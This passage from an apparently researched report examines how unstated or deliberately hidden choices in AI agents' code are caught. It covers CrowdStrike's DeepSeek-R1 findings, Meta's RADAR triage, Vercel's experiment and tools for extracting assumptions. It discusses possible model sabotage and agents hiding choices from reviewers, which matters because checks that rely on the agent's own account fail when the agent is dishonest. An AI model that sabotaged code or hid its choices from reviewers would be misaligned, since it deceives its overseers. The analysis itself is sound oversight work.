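If a model writes worse code for people its makers might dislike, sabotage is an obvious suspicion. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports this pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks with 121 variants of an irrelevant detail about who the code was for, and ran each task five times per variant. Another language model scored the results. In a sample of 85, it agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

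Without any such detail, 19% of the code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds. Each variant had 250 responses, from 50 tasks run five times, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 without the detail. Chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly 3% of the time, so three or four such gaps would be unsurprising when comparing 120 variants with the baseline. The pattern across topics is better evidence. CrowdStrike found that code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In a follow-up, the model repeatedly built a website with severe flaws for a Uyghur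 group, including one version where anyone could open the administrator's page. A football fan club's website had milder flaws.

Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that anyone intended it. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line also taught it to associate these groups with something bad, and that this affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to decide. The model could also have picked up the association from ordinary text.

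The flaws themselves are a clue to intent. One of CrowdStrike's examples, written for a financial institution in Tibet, was not valid code. A competent saboteur would want the program to run, because code that fails at once draws attention. Working code that repeatedly gave the same outsider access would be more suspicious, but proving intent would still require other evidence, such as training data or internal messages.

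A requester can usually act without proof that the choice was hidden on purpose. The administrator's page needs access control regardless of why it was left out. Intent matters more when deciding what else to check. Searching the rest of the code for the same mistake makes sense after an accident, but it may not be enough after sabotage, because the next flaw may look nothing like the first. Everything else from the same source is then suspect too.

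### Does deliberate hiding need its own defences?

For most requesters, ordinary unstated choices are almost certainly a larger problem today than deliberately hidden ones. They turn up in nearly any piece of work. For example, none of the twelve applications that Ong and Vikati tested limited login attempts, an omission that can happen without any intent to hide it. Deliberate hiding by an agent has so far appeared mainly in unusual tests. A team that treated every odd default as a possible attack would soon exhaust its reviewers.

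The reason for separate defences is the size of the possible loss. Suppose one change in 50 contains an unstated choice that costs the requester $500, an average of $10 per change. A backdoor in widely used software might cost $10 million, which would add the same $10 per change if only one change in a million contained one. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, auditors would have to check about three million changes, find no backdoor and be sure that they had missed none. In a small firm's internal tool, a backdoor might cost $100,000. The average costs would then be equal only if one change in 10,000 contained a backdoor, and nothing suggests that sabotage is that common. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the maintainers of widely used software, such as a login library, have more reason to worry about sabotage than the owners of small internal tools.

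Limits on what an agent can reach and a delay before a deletion becomes final work whether or not the agent hid its choice on purpose. So can ordinary code review, which is what the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code was doing. But a better summary, a decision record or a question to the agent helps only if the agent is honest, so a team that relies on those alone has no protection against deliberate hiding. For software that many people depend on, it is worth adding checks that don't use the agent's account, such as comparing the released files with the code that people approved.

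## Can software pick out the changes that a person should read?

Comparing a release with the approved code helps only if somebody read the code before approving it. Agents produce more code than reviewers can read closely, so some companies use review triage, in which software estimates the risk of each change and people read only some of them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published account. It describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves some changes at Meta without human review.

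In early 2021, the median code change at Meta spent only a few hours in review, though the slowest quarter took as much as a day longer (Meta, 2022). Since then, Adams and colleagues report, the number of changes per developer has risen by 51% in one year, and the number of significant lines in each change that a person merged has risen by 106%. If both figures are averages over the same changes, each developer now submits about three times as much code (1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1). Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. They also report that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, although they don't publish the figure, and that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

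### How a change gets through RADAR

A change has to pass five steps, and a failure at any of them sends it to a human reviewer.

1. *Source.* RADAR checks whether a person or a bot submitted the change and, if it was a bot, which one.
2. *Eligibility.* RADAR excludes open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code under financial-reporting controls. A bot must be on a list of approved sources. A person must have a suitable role and belong to a team with an on-call rota, so that somebody is responsible if the change breaks something.
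3. *Risk score.* A model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, which is a failure in a live service.
4. *Review by a language model.* Another model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe categories, such as removing unused code or adding tests, or risky ones, such as a bug or a security hole. To approve the change, it must find no sign of risk and be at least 8 out of 10 confident.
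5. *Final checks.* Conventional automated checks must also pass. RADAR then waits for a set time before merging a bot's change, and a person can still reject it during the delay.

People who submit a change that passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the change also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it.

The requirements depend on where the change came from:

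| Source of the change | Does a language model review each change? | Usual limit on the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A program that applies a fixed transformation | No | None |
| A bot that follows a prompt with a good safety record | Yes | Safest 50% of changes |
| Other AI bots | Yes | Safest 20% |
| A person | Yes | Safest 5% |

A fixed transformation, such as renaming a function everywhere it appears, applies the same rule in every file. An error in the rule would affect every result, but a person can review the rule once instead of reading all 5,000.

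A language model given the same prompt for each of 5,000 files may handle some detail differently in each, so approving the prompt doesn't amount to approving the results. Meta's bot for such work, RACER, was merging about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study, and people had revised roughly two in five of them before they were merged. RADAR therefore reviews each change separately. It also keeps a record for each prompt. To qualify, a prompt must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and have low rates of reverts and human rejections. Daily limits cap the number of changes from any one prompt.

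RADAR doesn't class many of the changes made by AI agents as bots' changes. If an engineer asks a coding agent for a feature and submits the result, RADAR treats the engineer as the author. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this blurs their categories. The strictest limit on the risk score therefore applies to much of the work where an agent is most likely to have made a decision on its own.

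### What the risk score measures

The limits in the table are percentiles. Suppose RADAR ranks 1,000 changes from least to most risky. A limit at the 5th percentile lets the 50 safest through, and one at the 50th lets 500 through. The ranking doesn't measure how dangerous any of them is. If every change became twice as likely to cause an incident and Meta recalculated the ranking, half would still qualify at the 50th percentile. The limit mainly controls how much people have to read, so Meta has to watch the results to find out whether the limit is safe.

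To explain what makes a good score, Adams and colleagues give the example of one that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose there are 10,000 changes and ten of them are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Harmless | 994 | 8,996 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Flagging 1,000 changes at random would catch one harmful change on average, so this score is six times better than chance. But a person who reads the flagged changes will find nothing harmful in 994 of them, and four harmful changes will still go through. RADAR can exclude some of those four by accepting only the safest half or twentieth of changes, instead of everything outside the riskiest tenth.

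Meta first used the score to relax its *code freezes*, periods such as the holiday shopping season when some teams stopped merging changes. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a change that scored above the limit still could not be merged during a freeze. The developer could wait for the freeze to end, make the change less risky or ask managers for an exception. Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, with little effect on live services. In RADAR, a low score can also replace a human reader, which is a more demanding use of the score.

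*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta calculates the risk score. Meta took a language model already trained on the company's past changes and trained it further on examples labelled 1 (risky) or 0 (not risky). The risk score for a new change is the probability that the model assigns to the label 1.

The model's input includes the change's title, summary and test plan as well as the code, so a misleading description could in principle lower the score. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, uses only the code change. This is mainly to avoid sensitive data and to cover new projects with no history, but it also prevents an author from lowering the score with a misleading description.

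### What RADAR's results show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. On its busiest days it reviewed 25,000. The changes RADAR reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate.

These comparisons can't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR picks out the changes least likely to cause trouble. In the example above, 6 in 1,000 flagged changes are harmful, compared with 4 in 9,000 unflagged ones, so flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely to be harmful even if nobody reviews anything. RADAR selects more strictly than in that example. If it took the safest half of all changes, a ratio of one to fifty would mean that this half contained about 2% of the incidents, which is plausible for a good score combined with a list of exclusions.

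The low rates could hide some harm. If human reviewers would have prevented half the incidents among these changes, the ratio would have been one to a hundred, but readers could not tell that from the published figures. Meta could find out by sending people a random half of the changes that RADAR is ready to approve. Adams and colleagues say that their comparison was not random.

The paper gives more direct evidence in a footnote. Experts examined all the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which probably means that a person reading the change wouldn't have caught the problem. But they made this judgement in hindsight, at the company that built RADAR.

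Meta also relaxed one limit from the 25th percentile to the 50th, after which RADAR approved 60% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues write that safety did not suffer, but readers can't check this because the paper gives only overall rates, not separate ones for before and after Meta relaxed the limit.

The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%". This is impossible, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Adams and colleagues don't publish the underlying times. DX's *What are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, which is a reduction of about 70%. If it means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, the reduction is about 77%. Either way, part of the gap must come from selection too, since simple changes close faster whoever reviews them.

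### A decision that breaks nothing

Suppose an agent tidies up an online shop's sign-up form, and the new version has the box for marketing emails already ticked. The form works and the tests pass, but thousands of customers then receive emails they never asked for, and in some countries the shop may be breaking the law. The owner would probably have wanted the box left empty, so the choice is consequential even though it doesn't cause a production incident.

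The risk score will probably be low for such a change, and for a change to a price or a retention period, because the score predicts incidents. A price that is 20% too low may even make the service look healthier, since orders go up. In the rule *p* × *L* > *c*, the score covers only losses that show up as failures, and it doesn't estimate *p*, the probability that the requester would have chosen otherwise.

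Better training on the same data wouldn't fix this, because an incident can become an example for the model only after someone notices it, reports it and traces it to a particular change. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), set at a large, unnamed technology company, covers only outages that people could attribute to a change. If the shop had made ten earlier changes like the ticked box and none had caused an outage, the model would learn from all ten that such changes are safe.

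The outcome figures would not reveal the problem either. A steady revert rate, like the one at the company whose output doubled, is weak evidence about choices that work as written. Adams and colleagues also note that developers may fix even a real fault without recording an incident.

RADAR's language-model reviewer could catch the ticked box. Besides looking for bugs, it is supposed to confirm that a bot's change doesn't alter business logic that needs human judgement. This check is the closest RADAR comes to searching for consequential choices, but the paper doesn't measure how well it works. A ticked box fits none of the listed signs of risk, which are complexity, large structural changes, bugs, slow performance and security holes. When a bot's change does alter what the program does, the reviewer assesses whether the change is correct and low-risk. Code that ticks the box is correct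 if the description says that the box starts ticked. One part of Meta relies almost entirely on this reviewer for bots' changes, because its limit on the risk score is so loose that the score has little effect.

### Rules about where a change is

RADAR also has rules that apply regardless of how risky a change looks. Code under financial-reporting controls, which the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires American companies to maintain, always goes to a person. Other rules do the same for changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. If the shop kept its prices in a protected folder, a person would see every price change, even those with very low risk scores.

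These rules work because some kinds of decision are concentrated in known places, so the person who writes a rule only has to foresee where a decision will be, not what it will be. Many GitHub projects write such rules in a file called CODEOWNERS, which lists the people responsible for each part of the code.

The box for marketing emails is harder to catch this way because it is in the code for a web page, among the fonts and colours. Few people would think to protect that file, and if they did, somebody would have to approve every change of colour. In Colorado's benefits system, nearly everything matters. A rule protecting the code that decides who qualifies would have sent the unlawful asset limit to a person, but also most other changes, so it would have done little to reduce what people had to read.

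In their guidelines for AI coding, the maintainers of PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, say they want each area's owner to have a chance to comment before a change goes in (PyTorch, 2026). If the owner doesn't respond within a set time, an ordinary review is enough. The maintainers doubt that the CODEOWNERS file is the best way to do this and would like some ownership rules that don't depend on files.

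They also plan an AI checker with a list of criteria for each part of the project. One criterion is whether a change adds a public interface, which other people's programs can call. Such interfaces are hard to remove once other programs depend on them. Software can check for them every time, which a reviewer may forget to do. The shop could write a similar criterion for any change to what customers agree to by default. A model would then only have to recognise that the default had changed, which is easier than judging whether the owner would mind. These criteria amount to the list of choices that always need a flag, applied to finished code. Somebody still has to think of each item in advance. PyTorch's guidelines describe a plan and report no results.

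Risk scores are less developed for configuration files, which contain many defaults, limits and retention periods. Meta wrote in 2025 that code changes caused more of its incidents than any other category, but configuration changes also caused many. Its models for scoring the risk of configuration changes were at an earlier stage.

### Vercel's comparison

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, published by the web hosting company Vercel, describes a smaller case with more usable numbers. It covers a single codebase that includes the company's marketing site, documentation and sign-up pages. Before the experiment, people had approved more than half of the codebase's pull requests without a comment.

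Vercel uses a general-purpose language model, rather than a score trained on past incidents, to read each pull request and label its risk by subject. Changes to login, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high-risk and need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, documentation, tests and the user interface are low-risk. The model must quote lines from the change and explain its reasoning before it gives a label, and if it finds no evidence of risk, it labels the change low-risk. Whatever the label, a person must review any change that touches more than 100 files or a protected folder.

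During the experiment, 671 low-risk changes skipped review, and developers reverted none of them. Engineers could still ask for a review, and developers reverted two of the 513 low-risk changes that got one. This is a better comparison than Meta's because both groups were labeled low-risk. The changes still weren't assigned to the groups at random, since engineers may have asked for reviews of the trickier ones. There were also too few reverts to show a difference between the groups. If two reverts fell at random among the 1,184 changes, both would be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The result does make a high revert rate unlikely, and Vercel puts the upper limit at 0.6% with 95% confidence.

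Vercel also gives actual times. The median change that skipped review took half an hour to merge, compared with 2.3 hours for reviewed changes.

Reviewers had just over five changes a week to read, down from 13, and reached large high-risk changes in 9 hours instead of 24.7. They raised security concerns in 27% of reviews, up from 6%. But they approved about 12% of high-risk changes with little or no scrutiny, almost the same share as before. The one rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had correctly labelled high-risk and a person had approved, so sending a change to a person does not guarantee that they will catch the problem.

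Vercel distinguishes *alignment* (agreeing on what to build and how) from *verification* (confirming that it works). It argues that most changes to a mature codebase need only verification. This is probably true of the styling and documentation corrections it has in mind. But an unstated choice is a failure of alignment, and the subject of a change doesn't show whether anyone agreed to it. The ticked box is a change to the user interface, so the model would probably label it low-risk.

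### Sending more people to the riskiest changes

Triage can also add reviewers. Paraspatki and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes at Meta that the Diff Risk Score ranked in the riskiest 5%. In one group, the system assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code. If an author tried to merge without approval from that person or another recommended reviewer, a warning appeared and prompted the author for a reason.

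Changes that got an extra reviewer drew more comments and revisions. The share that ended below the high-risk limit rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. Because the extra reviewer was assigned at random, the difference isn't a selection effect. But the main outcome is the same score that was used to pick the changes, and the trial doesn't show that fewer incidents followed. It also left out configuration changes.

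An extra reader could notice an unwanted choice as well as a bug, but would see only the changes scored as dangerous, which would rarely include the sign-up form.

### What teams try to minimise

Other organisations are adopting triage quickly. PyTorch now has its own version of RADAR, called GreenLight, which approves some of its maintainers' pull requests (InfoQ, *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight*, 2026). GitHub's Copilot agent can now approve pull requests too (Smith, *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, 2026). Because the method depends on trusting the author, PyTorch planned to restrict automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files concerned. This is a sensible protection against strangers but a weaker one against unstated choices, since a trusted maintainer may have barely read what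 an agent wrote, as one of the reviewers at Microsoft complained about senior colleagues.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) says the team at Anthropic aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing reverts or incidents. The team seems to be meeting this goal. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the team's merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that were reverted fell by over 40%.

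But a team that pursues this target by cutting review until something breaks will tend to remove the reviews that find only unwanted choices. Suppose its reviewers spend 100 hours a month on low-risk changes and catch ten unwanted defaults but no bugs. If the team stops those reviews, the number of reverts and incidents will stay the same, and the team will conclude that the 100 hours were wasted.

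paddo's main objection is that Claude both writes most of the code and reviews it. In paddo's own logs, a second company's model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29. One programmer's logs can't establish a general rate, but the figure suggests that different models miss different bugs. A second model should also help with defaults on which models differ, but it may do little for those they share, such as Claude Code's and Codex's habit of leaving login attempts unlimited.

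## Can the decisions be extracted from finished work?

Review triage narrows down which changes people read, but they still have to find the choices inside each one. The ticked box for marketing emails would be much easier to catch if the change came with a note such as "The box starts ticked but could start empty." Software can look for such choices by asking a language model which choices in the code the request didn't specify. It can also generate the program several times and check where the versions behave differently.

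### Asking a model for a list

AssumptionMiner, which Wu built around the definition of an implicit assumption, is designed to list such assumptions. Wu presents it as a way to generate code and assumptions together, but its three-stage algorithm starts from finished code, so a team could in principle run it on any agent's work.

1. *Extraction.* The tool sends a language model the request and the code. It asks for every design decision that the request doesn't require, with at least one realistic alternative to each. The model returns a record for each decision, with a description, a category, a reason, the alternatives, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a severity of low, medium or high.
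2. *Linking.* The tool converts the code into a syntax tree, which divides a program into nested parts such as functions, assignments and calls. The decision's category determines which kinds of part to search. For a decision about errors, for example, the tool searches the blocks that catch errors. It keeps any part that contains a keyword from the record. If that part is long, it keeps only the lines with the keyword.
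3. *Regeneration.* When a user revises a decision, the tool sends the model only the linked lines and five lines on either side, then puts the model's answer in their place. It works from the bottom of the file to the top, so that a longer or shorter answer doesn't shift the line numbers it still needs.

If the user of the login system replaces MD5 with bcrypt, the tool rewrites the password-hashing function and leaves the session code unchanged.

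The linking is only moderately accurate. Wu counted a link as correct if the lines shared by the tool's answer and the reference answer made up at least half of the lines that appeared in either. By this standard, 57% of the tool's links were correct on a set that people had checked, compared with 61% for a plain keyword search and 64% when a language model did the linking.

To test regeneration, Wu took the most severe decision in each of 180 programs and switched it to the first alternative. AssumptionMiner changed less code than the other methods. On a scale from 0 (identical text) to 1 (completely different), its revised programs were 0.24 from the originals, compared with 0.31 when a model edited the whole program and 0.55 when it started from scratch. But 17% of AssumptionMiner's revised programs no longer compiled, while all of the others did. The usual cause was that other code still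 depended on the original choice. After a switch to bcrypt, for example, the code that rejects a wrong password might still depend on the old function. Wu didn't test whether the programs that compiled implemented the requested change.

### What the scores measure

The benchmark contains 180 Python programs that average 11 lines each. Together they contain 676 assumptions in six categories, or about 3.8 per program.

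| Category | What it covers | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | What the program requires of its inputs | 203 |
| Error policy | How it signals a failure | 166 |
| Performance | Which algorithm or data structure it uses | 151 |
| Data format | What form its output takes | 143 |
| Persistence | Where and how it stores data | 8 |
| Security | Passwords, access and limits on attempts | 5 |

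Three standard measures describe how well a tool's list matches the reference list. *Precision* is the share of the tool's items that are correct. *Recall* is the share of the reference items that the tool found. *F1* combines the two and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a program contains five assumptions, and a tool lists four items, three of which are correct. Precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

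AssumptionMiner's best F1 without GPT-4o, the model that wrote the reference list, was 0.816, achieved by combining the answers of two open models. An item counts as correct if its category matches that of a reference item that hasn't already been matched. For example, if the reference item is that the program hashes passwords with MD5, and the tool lists unlimited login attempts instead, the tool gets credit for the MD5 choice it missed because both are security items.

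F1 fell to 0.66 when Wu used a stricter score that required the two descriptions to mean roughly the same thing. This score is approximate because software judged the similarity of meaning, using a cut-off that agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs. It is still more relevant to a requester, who needs to know which choice the agent made, not just that the code contains some choice about errors.

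The method of combining the two models keeps only the highest-confidence item in each category, so it also cannot list more than six choices or report two security problems in the same program.

Recall also depends on the reference list. Two developers checked GPT-4o's items for 30 of the programs and removed two of the 111, which suggests that the items are mostly real. Their check doesn't show which choices GPT-4o missed. A recall of 0.82 means that the tool matched 82% of the items GPT-4o listed, and it doesn't account for choices missing from that list.

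The average is also a poor measure of performance on the most serious choices, because a tool that missed all five security assumptions would lose less than one percentage point of recall. The two open models each had an F1 of about 0.5 on security. One listed seven security items, three of them correct, and the other listed ten, four of them correct. These figures are very rough because there were only five assumptions to find.

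Some of the individual mistakes are worrying. In one, the extractor reported that session tokens expired after an hour, although the code contained no expiry. A requester who believed this would be worse off than one with no list. In another, it missed the line `users = {}`, which kept all user data in memory, so accounts disappear whenever the program restarts. Nothing in the line's wording suggests a decision about storage.

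The wording of the review prompt seems to matter a lot. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) planted one open question in each of a set of small programming tasks. For ten of the tasks, a model reviewed the specification, tests and finished code for places where the code might diverge from what the requester intended. Only 4 of 30 reviews mentioned the planted question. A reviewer looking for faults may pass over a reasonable default, whereas Wu asked for decisions whether or not anything was wrong with them. When Mitsui had the model look for gaps in the request instead, all 30 reviews found the planted question, but they typically listed seven points each, and only 17% of the points concerned that question.

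### Extracting decisions from commits

Larger decisions might be easier to extract because there are fewer of them. *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (Karan, Dhar et al., 2026) tested four models on 30 commits from the open-source projects Cassandra, Hadoop and Tajo. For each commit, developers had described the underlying decision in the project's issue tracker. The models had to describe that decision using only the commit message and the code change.

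All four models scored at least 0.81 out of 1 on an automatic comparison of meaning, but scores on this measure tend to be high in general. One of the researchers also read the 60 answers from the best model, Gemini 3 Pro. When the model had no examples to imitate, about two-thirds of its answers were two to ten times as long as the developers' descriptions. Most included code-level details such as class names, and many described the change but not the reason for it.

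The decision in one Hadoop commit was to move the calculation of users' limits out of the code that handles regular status signals, because of a locking problem. The model listed the classes involved but didn't mention the problem. Showing it examples of well-written decisions shortened about half of the very long answers, but the reasons were still missing.

Karan and colleagues note that the reason for a change is usually recorded elsewhere, such as in an issue discussion or a design document. If an agent chose a default without considering alternatives, there may be no such record, and a model asked for the reason can only guess. The test was also easier than real use because Karan and colleagues picked commits that each carried out one clearly described decision. The results therefore don't show whether a model could find those commits among thousands of routine ones.

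### Comparing several versions

The other method doesn't require a model to recognise its own choices. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that when a model attempts a clear request several times, the resulting programs usually behave alike, even if their code looks different. If the request is unclear, the programs may behave differently. The system works in four steps.

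1. A model writes some test inputs. Simple software then produces many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list.
2. The model writes several versions of the program from the same request.
3. The system runs every version on every input. If any outputs differ, it treats the request as ambiguous.
4. The model compares the versions that differ and writes a question for the user.

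A later system, SpecFix, also measures how much the versions disagree. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, put versions with identical outputs into one group and calculate the entropy of the groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of versions in group *i*, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Suppose someone asks for a search function and doesn't say what should happen if nothing matches. A model writes ten versions:

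| What happens if nothing matches | Versions | *p* | −*p* log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function returns an empty list | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| It raises an error | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| It returns nothing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The entropy is about 1.3 bits. An even split between two behaviours would give 1 bit, and an even split among three about 1.6. ClarifyGPT's rule in effect flags any request with an entropy above zero, so a request is flagged even if only one version out of ten behaves differently.

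SpecFix instead uses the measure to rewrite the request so that the versions agree, guided by any worked examples in the request. If no example settles the point, it favours the reading that the model produces most often. For the search function, it would probably add an instruction to return an empty list. The entropy would then fall to zero although nobody had asked the requester, and the agent's choice would look like part of the request.

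Versions can also disagree because one contains a bug, even if the request left nothing open. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement to detect errors and reports that it identifies about two-thirds of incorrect programs. Telling a bug from a choice can be hard even for people. *TestJack* cites an earlier system that compared agents' code with the human-written solution. Of the agents' patches that behaved differently, only 28.6% were demonstrably wrong, and for most, the task didn't settle whether they were wrong.

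### When every version agrees

If all ten versions of the search function return an empty list, they form one group with *p* = 1, and the entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. The request is as vague as before, but a requester who wanted an error message gets no warning.

Models often settle on the same reading of a flawed task each time they attempt it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on small programming tasks that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and compared ten versions of each program. In 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten versions behaved identically on the tests. In 23% to 55% of the tasks, the versions agreed on a reading that failed the original task's tests.

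One task, unclear even before anyone altered it, was to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions consistently returned the largest number of any kind, while the task's tests required the largest whole number. Either interpretation is defensible, but comparing the solutions would not have revealed the ambiguity because they all used the same reading.

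More versions help, but with diminishing returns, and no number of them will reveal an alternative that the model never produces. If the model produces an alternative 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten versions will all miss it, and a 28% chance that 25 will. Richter and Papadakis calculate that about 300 identical versions are needed to be 95% confident that the chance of a different reading is below 1%. For 378 small tasks, they put the cost with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $1.30 for one version of each, $13 for ten and $391 for 300. The last is only about a dollar per task, but each task is a single short function. Making the model's output more random also helps a little, at no extra cost.

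Coding agents' strong defaults make this worse, because comparing applications doesn't reveal a choice they all share. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), agents with no existing code to imitate almost always chose the same option on matters such as error handling and field naming. Comparing all twelve of Ong and Vikati's applications, for example, would not have exposed the missing limit on login attempts.

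Using several different models may help, since they don't share all their defaults, but they can also disagree for reasons other than ambiguity in the task. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often pairs of programs had different test results, using 164 tasks with both clear and ambiguous wordings. Two programs by GPT-4 differed 23% of the time with clear wording and 31% with ambiguous wording. Across five models, the rates were 51% and 57%. The models were old and of very unequal ability, so stronger ones would probably disagree less often. But most of the disagreement in this test can't have come from the ambiguity, and someone looking for open questions would have had to sort through it.

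Some choices, such as MD5 in the login system, show up only in stored files, so comparing outputs would miss them. The test inputs also have to trigger the difference. Two versions of the shop's deletion job, with limits of 90 and 180 days, behave identically unless the test data includes an account that has been idle for between 90 and 180 days.

### Naming a question, then building two answers

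Mitsui combines the two methods to avoid the problem of agreement. A model first lists the questions that a request leaves open. For each question, it writes two short programs based on different answers and proposes an input for which their outputs should differ. The system runs both programs and keeps the input only if the outputs do differ.

Suppose someone requests a function that calculates the volume of a sphere from its radius, but doesn't say how to handle a negative radius. One program raises an error and the other uses the number as given. A radius of 3.5 gives the same volume in both, so the system would reject it as a test. A radius of −2 gives an error in one and a volume of −33.51 in the other. The requester can then choose between these two results without reading any code.

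The instructions require two different answers, so the method doesn't depend on the model disagreeing with itself by chance. Mitsui tested it with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on 40 tasks, each with one planted question. Both models produced an input that separated the two intended answers in 37 tasks (92.5%). After Mitsui excluded inputs that were unusable or that separated the answers for an unrelated reason, such as a bug in one of the reference programs, 34 tasks remained for Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 for GPT-5.5.

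Ordinary tests did much worse. Of 600 test sets that three models wrote for the same tasks, 42.7% contained no test that could distinguish the two answers.

These results are promising, but a model also drafted the planted questions, so they are all questions a model can generate. If the model overlooks the need to limit login attempts, it won't build a program that limits them. The tasks are also single functions, and Mitsui didn't measure how much of a person's time the choices would take.

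### Which choices should come first?

The methods have different costs and weaknesses:

| Method | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listing choices | One extra model request per program | Choices that the model doesn't recognise as choices |
| Comparing versions | Ten or more versions of the program, and a way to run them | Choices on which the versions agree, and those that don't affect the outputs it compares |
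| Building two answers | Two short programs for each open question, plus retries | Questions that the model doesn't think of |

Of the three methods, only listing works easily on large projects or on documents. Few teams would pay an agent to build a whole application ten times, and an agent can't safely repeat a destructive action, such as deleting a production database, to see whether the results differ.

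Even a complete list of assumptions would need sorting. The typical change at the company whose output doubled was 61 lines, which would contain about 21 assumptions at the benchmark's rate of 3.8 per 11 lines. The rate for professional code could be quite different, but a reviewer with a queue of such changes would probably stop reading the lists.

None of the methods reliably ranks the most consequential choices first. AssumptionMiner comes closest, because it labels each choice's severity in red, amber or green. But the model assigns the severity, and Wu reports no test of whether people agree with its ratings. Like any agent, the model is also badly placed to estimate *L*.

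Entropy can be used to estimate *p*, the probability that the requester would have chosen otherwise, only if the model's versions vary in the same proportions as requesters' wishes. Under that assumption, if four of the ten search functions don't return an empty list, there is a 40% chance that the requester doesn't want one. But nothing ensures that the proportions match. When all the versions agree, the estimate of *p* is zero, even if the requester would object strongly. Entropy also contains no information about *L*.

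He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, improve on a simple count of groups by measuring how far apart the groups are. They run ten versions on ten inputs and, for each pair of groups, calculate *d*ᵢⱼ, roughly the share of inputs on which the two give different results. One of their scores is then

Σ *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of groups.

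In the search example, suppose the groups differ on only one input in ten, the one where nothing matches. The score is (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.027. If they differed on every input, it would be 0.27. Scores of this kind predict fairly well whether a program is correct, which is what the researchers designed them to do.

They would be a poor guide to consequences, though. Suppose half the versions of the shop's deletion job delete paying subscribers who never log in, half keep them, and one test account in a hundred belongs to such a subscriber. The distance between the two groups is 0.01. If the versions instead differed in how they write the date in a log entry for every account, the distance would be 1, so the date format would score a hundred times higher than the deletion of paying subscribers.

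A data analyst can test whether a choice matters by running the alternatives and checking whether the conclusion changes, but most software has no single conclusion to compare. A more practical way to sort a list of extracted choices may be to put first the kinds that the requester always wants flagged. None of these studies tried this, and sorting can't recover a choice that is missing from the list.

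## Should the agent ask before it decides?

If the requester sees a list of choices only after the work is finished, changing one means changing code that other code may already depend on. The requester can settle the same choice in a few seconds if the agent asks beforehand. But usually a model has to notice the question first, and it tends to miss the same things as the one that writes the code.

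### Early systems

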